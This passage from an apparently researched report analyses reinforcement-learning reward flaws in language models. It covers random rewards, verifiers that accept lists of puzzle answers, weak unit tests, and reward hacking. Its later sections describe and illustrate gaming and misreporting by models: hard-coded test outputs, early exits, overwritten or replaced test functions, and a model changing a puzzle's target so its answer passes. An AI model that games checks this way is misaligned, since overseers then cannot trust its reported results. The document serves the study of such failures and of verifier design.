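In a group of 16, the expected damage is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The smaller variance would explain why runs of strong models fluctuate less.

However, the formula doesn't explain why scores rise. The damage is also 1.75 when only 2 responses are correct. More importantly, the expected damage equals the whole advantage that an exact checker would have given, because a random reward gives correct responses no advantage on average. A strong model loses less by this measure because it had less left to learn, but the random reward still doesn't push it towards correct answers on average.

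The supporting experiments are more persuasive than the formula. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, improved with random rewards both with and without clipping, although ordinary Llama models had not. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, despite possible contamination.

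These runs show that the effect extends beyond Qwen models. They don't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues say both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher were contaminated on MATH-500.

### Evidence from 2026

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers in a Qwen checkpoint that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. As training on incorrect rewards proceeded, the model assigned higher probability to MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues traced the difference to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated problems by rescaling particular neurons there.

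This is evidence that memory played a role on MATH-500, but the way the problems were selected weakens it. Yan and colleagues treated every problem that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, so they would also count a problem that the model newly solved because of better formatting. The score on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute that gain to formatting and to ability the model already had.

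The strongest evidence that contamination isn't the full explanation comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used synthetic arithmetic problems, which a model can't have memorised, and checkpoints saved during OLMo-2-7B's training. One checkpoint came from the end of pre-training, which used mostly web text, and another from early in mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused data.

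They generated responses from each checkpoint, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same responses and rewards. Each combination had 16 runs of 500 updates:

| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
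| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the quality of the sampled responses can't be the whole explanation, though Chen and colleagues treat it as one. The checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy, so a model doesn't need to be strong on a task to benefit.

The best results overstate the typical gain. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points to reach 80.0%, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Gains were more widespread in the last row, where the runs other than the best gained nearly 12 points on average. This variation between runs may explain why Wu and colleagues saw no stable gain on new arithmetic while Mao and colleagues found large gains in some runs.

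A second experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, a later mid-training checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% across 32 seeds. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random questions can't teach arithmetic, and they have no answers for the model to recall. More plausibly, training changed how the model responded to the instruction, for example by making it more likely to reason step by step and finish with an answer in the right form.

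The evidence suggests that random updates sometimes move a model towards useful behaviour it could already produce. Clipping may make this more likely, and memorised answers probably add to the gain on MATH-500, but neither is necessary in every case. It is still hard to predict which models or seeds will benefit.

### A higher score without a higher reward

A policy can't exploit a random reward, because every response has the same expected reward. If a fair coin decides the reward, the expected value is 0.5 whether the policy solves the problem, writes Python or leaves the answer blank. The training reward stays flat while the benchmark score rises, whereas in the judge runs the reward rose and the policy stopped solving problems.

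A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could see a gain of 20 points and credit the new reward for it, when a random reward would have raised the score nearly as much. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing rewards on several model families, and their slides also recommend comparing them with spurious rewards.

Incorrect rewards are different because the policy can earn more by giving the wrong answers used as labels. Those answers are false positives, and would be exploits if training made them more common. But each wrong answer earns a reward on only one problem, while writing code or finishing with a readable answer can help on every problem. These general habits can transfer to MATH-500 through shared parameters without the particular wrong answers. Shao and colleagues add that many incorrect labels were close to the true values and so still rewarded largely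 correct reasoning.

### What a KL penalty should do

Only Chen and colleagues state a KL coefficient in their account of the training:

| Study | KL status |
|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | not disclosed, probably absent |
| Wu and colleagues | not disclosed; printed objective includes a β term |
| Chen and colleagues | absent (β = 0) |
| Yan and colleagues | analysed a checkpoint from Shao and colleagues |
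| Mao and colleagues | not disclosed |

The original runs probably had no KL penalty. Chen and colleagues say they used the same hyperparameter configuration, and they list a KL coefficient of 0. The slides also label part of the GRPO objective "Unused", which may refer to the KL term.

Under a random reward, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is the reference policy, in line with Rad and colleagues' result for J = 0. The KL term pulls the policy back towards the reference, while clipping pushes it towards responses it already finds likely. To first order, only these two effects have a consistent direction. A KL penalty should therefore shrink the effect of random rewards, both by opposing the clipping bias and by limiting how far the policy drifts. None of the runs above tests this prediction.

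The size of the KL coefficient, β, would probably matter. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, clipping affected about one token in 1,000, and the average positive part of the advantage was about 0.48, so the average push from clipping was roughly 0.0005 per token. For a token whose probability has doubled since the start of training, the estimator in *DeepSeekMath* gives a pull of 0.5β. At β = 0.04 that pull is 0.02, about 40 times the push from clipping, while at β = 0.001 it is 0.0005, about equal to the push. The comparison is crude because clipping acts mostly on rare tokens and the KL term mostly on tokens whose probabilities have changed. Still, it suggests that a β of 0.04 could suppress much of the effect and that a β of 0.001 might not.

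The same prediction doesn't apply to format rewards, which the policy can increase. If half of a model's responses already contain a box, always writing one requires a KL divergence of at least ln(2), or about 0.69. At β = 0.04, the minimum penalty is about 0.03 and the reward rises by 0.5, so the policy would still have a strong incentive to learn the format.

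## Logic puzzles in which models listed the answers and skipped the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier tests the rule on those same examples, so it rewards correct rules but also responses that just list the examples' labels. Several already trained models gave such responses, and in a controlled experiment a model learned to give them during training.

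### A train puzzle with two accepted answers

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each puzzle describes a set of trains, whose cars have properties such as colour and length, and gives the direction in which each train travels. The model has to write the shortest rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. A small puzzle of this kind might look like this:

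| Train | First car | Second car | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | red, short | blue, long | east |
| train1 | green, short | red, long | east |
| train2 | blue, short | green, short | west |
| train3 | green, long | blue, long | west |

Here a train is eastbound if it has a red car. No other single colour or length separates the two groups. The model writes its rule in Prolog, a logic programming language in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

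```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

A model that skipped the reasoning could write this instead:

```
eastbound(train0).
eastbound(train1).
```

These lines are true of the two trains they name, but they give no way to classify a fifth train.

The verifier loads the response into Prolog with the descriptions of the trains and checks whether Prolog can derive that each train is eastbound. To earn the full reward, a response must make this derivable for every eastbound train and for no westbound one. The red-car rule meets this requirement because train0 and train1, the eastbound trains, are the only ones with a red car. The list meets it by naming those two trains, and it doesn't need to mention train2 and train3 because Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false. The verifier therefore accepts both responses.

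Testing only the labels made sense because the same rule can be written with its conditions in a different order or with different variable names, so comparing answers with a stored rule would reject many correct ones. *SLR* calls this verifier a "perfect symbolic judge", but its main training experiment taught models to imitate correct rules, so it didn't test what a policy would learn from the judge's rewards.

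### Isomorphic perturbation testing

To tell rules from lists, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues test each response a second time on a copy of the puzzle with different names. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing:

1. The model answers the original puzzle.
2. The verifier tests the response on the original trains. This is extensional verification, which considers only the labels that the response produces.
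3. A program gives every train and car a new name, such as t1 for train0 and c1 for its first car. The colours, lengths and directions stay the same, and each car stays with its train.
4. The verifier tests the unchanged response on the renamed trains. This is isomorphic verification.
5. A response that passes the first test and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

The red-car rule passes both tests because t1 still has a red car. The list fails the second because it names train0, so Prolog can no longer derive that t1 is eastbound. The new names must not appear in the original puzzle, because if the four trains only swapped names at random, the list would still pass one time in six.

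Some shortcuts look more like rules. On one problem, GPT-5 wrote a rule whose conditions named individual cars, joined by semicolons, which mean "or" in Prolog. If car0_1 and car1_1 are the first cars of train0 and train1, the equivalent for the small puzzle is:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1) ; has_car(T, car1_1).
```

A verifier that checked only for the form of a rule would accept this, but renaming the cars exposes the shortcut. Helff and colleagues suggest that training pressure may have encouraged the model to conceal it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt specifies a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.`, and a model that had failed to find the real rule could have written this to follow the instruction, without hiding anything.

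Renaming also misses some answers that don't generalise. For example, a rule could classify a train as eastbound if it has a red short car and a blue long car, or a green short car and a red long car. This rule only describes train0 and train1 individually, but it passes both tests because renaming doesn't change colours or lengths. Isomorphic verification is a better estimate of the true reward than the label test, but it can still be too high. Testing the rule on new trains would catch more of these answers.

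### Which finished models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers, and took one response per puzzle. Hard puzzles contain 24 to 32 trains, and their rules have four or five conditions. The last column below gives the share of hard puzzles each model solved with a rule that passed isomorphic verification.

| Model | Basic shortcuts | Easy shortcuts | Medium shortcuts | Hard shortcuts | Hard puzzles solved |
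|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2–7% |
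| GPT-5 chat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, took the shortcut on 74% of hard puzzles. It found a valid rule for only 3%, but a verifier that tested only labels would mark about 77% as solved, compared with 50% for GPT-5. Nano also accounts for 368 of the 500 shortcuts in the table, so the overall rise with difficulty mostly reflects this one model. GPT-5 mini shows the same pattern to a lesser extent.

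The leaderboard in *SLR* credits GPT-5 nano with 2% of hard puzzles. It lists the same cost and nearly the same token count as the other publication, so both scores probably come from the same responses, with most of the lists rejected in *SLR*. The judge described in *SLR* also requires a valid Prolog rule, which might exclude bare facts, but neither publication explains the difference. The 74% therefore measures how often nano's responses would fool a test that checks only labels. They may have fooled the benchmark's original scoring less often.

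More reasoning effort increased both shortcuts and real solutions. At low effort, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts and solved 8% of the hard puzzles. At high effort, it took 83 shortcuts across all tiers and solved 44% of the hard puzzles. Between medium and high effort, shortcuts grew faster than real solutions, rising from about 24% to 35% of the hard-puzzle answers that a label test would accept. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may spend some of the extra computation on finding ways to exploit the verifier. Alternatively, a model with more time may check its candidate rules, find that they fail, and fall back on a list that fits the examples. OpenAI doesn't release these models' full reasoning, so the counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

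The table supports a weaker claim than Helff and colleagues' conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Every model that took shortcuts is one they classify as RLVR-trained, but so are Olmo 3 7B and 32B, which took none. Their classification of OpenAI's models is a presumption. The models they don't classify as RLVR-trained also had fewer opportunities to show shortcuts. Only 47% to 61% of Ministral's responses were valid Prolog, and an invalid response can't pass either test. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 wrote fewer than half a million tokens each over the whole benchmark, compared with 13.1 million for GPT-5 mini at high effort. If shortcuts come from long reasoning on problems a model can't solve, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 might have avoided them only because they wrote so little.

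The two 32B Olmo models are a closer comparison because Olmo 3.1 continues Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning run. Olmo 3 took no shortcuts after 750 training steps, and Olmo 3.1 took 13 after 2,300. That difference is too large to attribute to chance in sampling the responses, but it comes from a single training run. Olmo 3.1 also solved 81% of the basic puzzles, compared with 99% for Olmo 3, so the longer training changed more than its use of shortcuts.

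The extra training probably didn't reward lists of trains directly. The datasets listed in *Olmo 3* cover mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, and don't include SLR-Bench. The team tried a verifier for puzzles but didn't find it useful. If the longer training caused the shortcuts, it presumably did so by strengthening a more general habit. The finished models' lists are false positives, but without measurements taken during training, nobody can tell whether a reward made them more common.

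### The same model trained with two verifiers

Helff and colleagues tested that directly by training two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, the 7B model just before Olmo's reinforcement learning. Both copies trained on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. One received its reward from extensional verification and the other from isomorphic verification, with all other settings the same. They tracked both scores in each run, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

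In the run that rewarded correct labels, the two scores stayed close until about step 250. The extensional score then kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. If every response earns either 0 or 10, a gap of that size means about 35% of responses were shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi classify this as a plateau, because the true reward stalled but did not fall. In the run that rewarded isomorphic verification, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

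This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of finished models, because the two runs differed only in the verifier. The list in the first run meets this report's definition of an exploit. But there was only one run per verifier, and other experiments have found large differences between seeds, so another seed could change both the step at which the scores diverged and the final gap. The second run also shows only that the policy didn't learn to name particular trains, because an answer that described each eastbound train by its colours and lengths would earn the same score from both verifiers.

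Listing the answers works on every puzzle, while most rules work on only a few, so training could spread lists the same way it spread the short strings that fooled language-model judges. Helff and colleagues don't report how often the policy wrote lists before training. Lists may have been rare then, because the released Olmo 3 7B, which was trained from the same checkpoint with Olmo's ordinary reinforcement learning, wrote none in 1,000 puzzles.

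### Verifiers that accept too much or too little

The label test is too lenient. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared verifiers that score too high with ones that score too low. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request, and used an exact program to work out which facts the decision depended on. Training on the exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One lenient verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant extra facts. The model learned to pad its explanations with them, and the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Among the verifiers that scored too low, one using an outdated copy of the access policy did little harm, but one with heavy random noise lowered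 the true score to 0.641. After adjusting for how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and how many training steps produced an update, Arunkumar and colleagues found that lenient verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. A second implementation showed an effect in the same direction, but the damage from the lenient verifier was only 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. The published settings don't list a KL coefficient, so it is unclear whether the training used a KL penalty.

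### What is known about the KL penalty

Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 were trained without a KL penalty, since the final training objective in *Olmo 3* has no KL term. The two controlled runs probably had no penalty either, but Helff and colleagues give no value of β and write only that they followed the default Olmo 3 setup. Whether the GPT-5 models were trained with a KL penalty is not disclosed.

None of these runs has a counterpart that is known to have used a penalty, so its effect can only be estimated. Two features of the Olmo setup would make any given β weaker than in the earlier examples. The maximum reward is 10 instead of 1, and the Olmo team does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel out the larger scale. By the one-prompt formula, the break-even β is then ten times as high:

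$$\beta=\frac{10}{\ln(1/f)} .$$

This gives about 1.4 for a list that the policy initially writes once in 1,000 responses, and about 0.9 for one that it writes once in 100,000. At this reward scale, a β of 0.04 restrains the policy only as much as a β of 0.004 would with a maximum reward of 1.

Even a small KL penalty could help on puzzles that the policy already solves fairly often, because the penalised optimum keeps the starting ratio of rules to lists. It would help much less on the hard puzzles. The released Olmo 3 7B solved 1% of the medium puzzles and none of the hard ones, and if the policy starts from a similar level, lists could make up most of the accepted answers there even at the penalised optimum. The isomorphic verifier gives those lists no reward, and it only requires renaming the trains and rerunning the test.

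## Weak unit tests that rewarded wrong programs

In the logic puzzles, one shortcut worked on every problem, and the policy used it more as training went on. Test suites for code also accept wrong answers, but the mistakes they miss usually differ from task to task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on such tests without a KL penalty. The tests rewarded many wrong programs, but the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training.

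### How an ordinary mistake passes

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the policy writes this:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

The task has three tests:

```python
assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert second_largest([10, 4, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([-5, 0, -1]) == -1
```

The program sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. It doesn't remove duplicates, so for [5, 5, 3] it returns 5 instead of 3. It still passes all three tests because none of them contains a repeated number. The program doesn't look up the test inputs or tamper with the tests, and it looks like an honest attempt with a common mistake.

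Zhang calls such cases natural false positives because nobody added them deliberately. They are systematic because the same wrong program passes every time the policy writes it.

### How often real test suites accept wrong code

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily a model could write wrong code that passes the tests. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to reported bugs in real Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4 saw the bug report, the tests and part of the reference fix, and tried to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix and counted only those that behaved differently from it.

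Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4%. The audit's first version reported 28.6%, but on three of the tasks it counted, the supposed exploits were just the reference fix. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, or on 32.0% when it saw none of the reference fix. These rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests, and don't measure how often a policy would write such exploits while trying to solve the task.

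Rajan also examined patches from agents that were trying to solve their tasks. Developers had kept these patches because they passed the tests, and had used them to fine-tune a coding model. Among 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case the bug report described. A language-model review judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, with a range of 6.4% to 10.5% across reviews. No person checked these judgments. One accepted patch loaded only 400 of a library's 589 lexers, which split source code into tokens.

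Rajan trained no models, and the audit's first version named a controlled training comparison as the natural next step. Zhang ran one.

### An experiment that changed only the tests

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward if it passed MBPP's original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests per task from an extension called MBPP+. Both sets used the same five seeds, 400 steps, and eight responses per group. Training used no KL penalty (β = 0) and no reference model.

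Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the tasks, the number of runs and the criterion for success before collecting the data. It tested whether training with the original tests would lower the policy's score on 292 held-out tasks by at least 1.5 percentage points. Zhang scored these tasks with the larger test sets, whichever tests had supplied the training reward.

The original tests rewarded about 58.8% of responses during training, and the MBPP+ tests rewarded 50.4%, a difference of 8.37 points. False positives account for the whole difference, since they made up 8.82% of all responses in the original-test runs, or about 15% of the rewarded ones. Without them, the success rate in those runs would have been 50.0%.

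The models trained with MBPP+ had held-out scores only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weak tests, and the upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin. This rules out a large absolute loss from the weak tests. But training raised held-out scores by only about two points, so the weak tests could still have reduced what the policy learned by about a third.

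On 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were weak, which Zhang also analyzed separately, the models trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind. This is only weak evidence that the training did harm on such tasks, because Zhang chose the comparison after seeing the data, five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and the difference went the other way in a second model family.

### Which false positives were really wrong

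MBPP+ also has faulty tests, so a program that fails them may still be correct. In one task, the function has to find the longest run of capital letters. Because the reference program that generated the expected answers had a bug, the test required 0 for "Aaa" when the correct answer is 1.

Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives in the Qwen runs by written rules that a human adjudicator had approved. This confirmed 47.57% as wrong programs (confidence interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the rest failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, ambiguous task descriptions or time limits. An early version of the rules had put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in MBPP+. By the final count, about 4% of all responses in the original-test runs were confirmed wrong programs that earned a reward.

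### Finding the weak tests before training

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and ran them on both test sets. A task's leakiness is the fraction of programs that fail MBPP+ among those that pass the original tests. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail MBPP+, the leakiness is 0.4.

This score predicted fairly well where false positives would later earn rewards. Across tasks, its rank correlation with the false-positive share during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed the result. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

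The audit can miss weak tests when few samples pass. Training later revealed false positives on 74 tasks that had appeared clean. But repairing the tests for just 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives, although some of those repairs belong in MBPP+.

Adding tests can also make a verifier reject correct code. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the false-positive rate on a problem from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions they accepted fell from 100% to 80.52%. In Rajan's repair experiment, 61.9% of the model-written tests that produced a clear result rejected the reference fix.

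### Why the wrong programs did not take over

One might expect an exploit to grow during training when the verifier accepts many wrong programs and there is no KL penalty. The original tests did give training wrong programs to reinforce. In 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted response, every accepted response was a false positive, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that failed MBPP+.

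Yet false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. They were already near this level in the first few steps. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other model families and found no growth there either:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the audit | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
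| False positives confirmed as wrong programs | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Share of false positives among rewarded responses | flat | fell slightly | flat |

The Llama figure of 62.78% is the least certain because Zhang audited those programs less thoroughly.

Zhang argues that the weak tests selected errors the models already made, and that training did not teach them new ones. Zhang checked this on 11 tasks with recurring wrong outputs. On nine, the untrained models' false positives gave the recurring wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single wrong program.

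The presence of these errors before training is not enough to support that reading, because even an exploit that later takes over must begin as something the model can produce. The flat trend is better evidence, but it measures false positives as a share of rewarded responses. If the pass rate rises while that share stays constant, the policy writes more false positives overall. By one estimate, false positives in longer Llama runs rose by 0.155 points per 100 steps as a share of all responses, which Zhang attributes to the rising pass rate early in training.

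The kind of error probably also matters. Failing to remove duplicates earns a reward only on tasks where duplicates matter and the tests omit them. Egashira and colleagues found that writing "python" earned a reward on every problem in their arithmetic runs, so each update could reinforce the same habit. They also tried a systematic false positive that the policy could hardly exploit, and it only delayed learning. Zhang's result also fits the multiplication experiments of Li, Pandey and Chen, where wrong answers that worked on only one problem became less common.

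Task-specific errors also had little time to grow during the runs. Zhang's totals imply about 800 groups per run, so the policy trained on each of the 250 tasks only about three times.

### Longer runs and larger models

Zhang preregistered a continuation of the experiment, with new 800-step runs for the DeepSeek and Llama models and three seeds for each set of tests. The share of groups in which the only programs that passed were wrong did not grow in either family. The DeepSeek result is fairly informative because the experiment would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. The Llama result is less informative because the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points over the whole run. These runs reused 250 short tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for longer programs or larger models.

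In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, a separate group (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a 9-billion-parameter model that fixed bugs in real projects. They confirmed that 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed the tests before training were false positives. They then added tests to 143 of their 512 training tasks and compared runs with and without the additions. Without the added tests, about 19% of the policy's passing patches on those tasks would have failed them, and this rate held steady during training.

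Training with the additional tests barely changed the policy. It passed those tests 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often in the two seeds that the group could compare, and held-out scores showed no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that the false positives were harmless, because the new tests caught only about a quarter of them, the held-out benchmarks can also accept wrong patches, and each run covered each task only about 2.5 times.

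*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a worse outcome. When its developers added problems with weak tests to their code training, accuracy on held-out problems dropped suddenly partway through. They attribute the drop to the weak tests rewarding wrong programs. Adding unfiltered problems changed more than the strength of the tests, so this comparison isolates the cause less well than Zhang's. Still, it gives reason to doubt that natural false positives are always harmless.

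### What a KL penalty could have changed

For a single prompt, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same ratio of wrong to correct programs among accepted responses as the reference policy. In Zhang's audit of the untrained Qwen model, 15.3% of the accepted programs were wrong. After 400 training steps without a penalty, the share was still about 15%, so there was almost no drift in it for a penalty to prevent.

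A KL penalty would also have done little to discourage errors the models already made often. On the 11 tasks with recurring wrong outputs, those outputs appeared in 29% to 73% of the untrained models' samples. At β = 0.04, a model that went from producing a wrong output 29% of the time to always producing it would incur a penalty of only about 0.05, while its reward could rise by as much as 0.71 if no other output had passed the tests.

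In a longer run, the penalty could help on tasks where a correct program is fairly common but a wrong one starts out more common. But on tasks where nearly every accepted program was wrong, Zhang found a correct solution in only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards. Preserving the starting ratio of wrong to correct programs on those tasks would leave nearly all accepted programs wrong.

In the DeepSeek runs, the share of false positives fell slightly without any penalty, and a strong one would have opposed that fall.

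Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.001, and their false-positive rate was also steady. Their model, tasks and tests all differed from Zhang's, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of the penalty. The results do show that false positives can persist with or without a light penalty.

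## Special-casing and tampering with unit tests

Incorrect programs that pass weak tests mostly contain ordinary mistakes, and in Zhang's runs those mistakes did not become more common. A policy can also earn the reward by exploiting the tests. Special-casing means writing code that returns the expected outputs of known tests without solving the task. Test tampering means changing or bypassing the test harness, the code that runs the tests, so that it reports success. In several open experiments, these exploits came to appear in most of a policy's responses, sometimes within 100 training steps.

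### How a program passes without solving the task

The earlier task of returning the second-largest number in a list had three tests, with expected results of 2, 7 and −1. A policy that knew the tests could pass them with this program:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    if nums == [1, 2, 3]:
        return 2
    if nums == [10, 4, 7]:
        return 7
    return -1
```

The special-cased function returns −1 for every list that isn't hard-coded. To write it, the policy needs access to the tests, either through examples in the prompt or by reading the test file.

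A policy can tamper with tests without knowing the expected results, but its response must be able to affect the process that checks it. This can happen when a harness runs the policy's program alongside the tests and then looks only for a simple sign of success, such as an exit code of 0, which a program returns to the operating system when it finishes without an error.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large models on coding tasks with many weaknesses of this kind. The models found all of these exploits:

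| Exploit | How it earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Hard-coded outputs | The program contains the expected outputs, or reads them from the test files and returns them. |
| Objects equal to anything | The program returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. |
| Early exit | The program ends the process with a success code before the tests can fail. |
| Altered test reporting | A changed configuration file makes the test framework skip the tests. |
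| Overwritten tests | The program replaces the test code or test data with a version that it passes. |
| Replaced components | The program substitutes its own version of a library or system tool that the tests rely on. |

Some exploits don't clearly count as either special-casing or tampering. One model, asked to write a compression algorithm, saved the original data to a file and returned a short string as the "compressed" version. Its decompressor then read the data back from the file. The program compressed nothing, though it didn't alter the tests or look up their answers.

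### A number puzzle with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which a policy can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with its test. The puzzle is to reach a target by combining all the given numbers with basic arithmetic. The policy receives one file with the puzzle and another with the function that checks the answer. It must return both and can edit either, so it can pass without solving the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues separately check each answer against the original puzzle, so they know the true reward exactly.

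Of eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six improved at the puzzle. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to reach 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. After three failed attempts, it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. After training, about 60% of its responses were hacks, all of which changed the target rather than editing the test.

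Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether the other six models would hack after seeing examples of hacking. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those, or roughly 190, were hacks, because o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The filter couldn't remove these hacks because they passed the test. They trained the six models on this data before reinforcement learning.

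Gupta and Joshi conclude that two of the six models learned to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training, and their true reward fell. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its most probable responses, nearly always by replacing the check with one that accepts everything. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacked examples and repeated the training, this model's hacking rate stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the hacked examples caused the hacking, rather than the extra training in general.

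The count of two in six depends on how much of the data is hacked. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on the original data. In a further experiment, it reached about 80% after training on 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) were hacks. The original data contained more hacks but also far more honest solutions, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. The honest solutions may have helped the model earn the reward properly.

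Training on mostly honest examples before reinforcement learning may have reduced hacking in one model. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached about 60% with reinforcement learning alone, but levelled off at about 19% when the model was first trained on the dataset with 5% hacks.

Some of the behaviour carried over to HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, where Khalifa and colleagues let the models see up to three tests per task. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after both stages of training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Here the models mostly hard-coded the visible answers instead of replacing the check. These figures are approximate because a language model, GPT-5 nano, labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

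The published training settings list no KL coefficient.

### A policy that replaced its test function

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) gave Qwen3-4B a less obvious opportunity to tamper. The model solved medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, with its reasoning mode turned off. Each prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining one with the same name.

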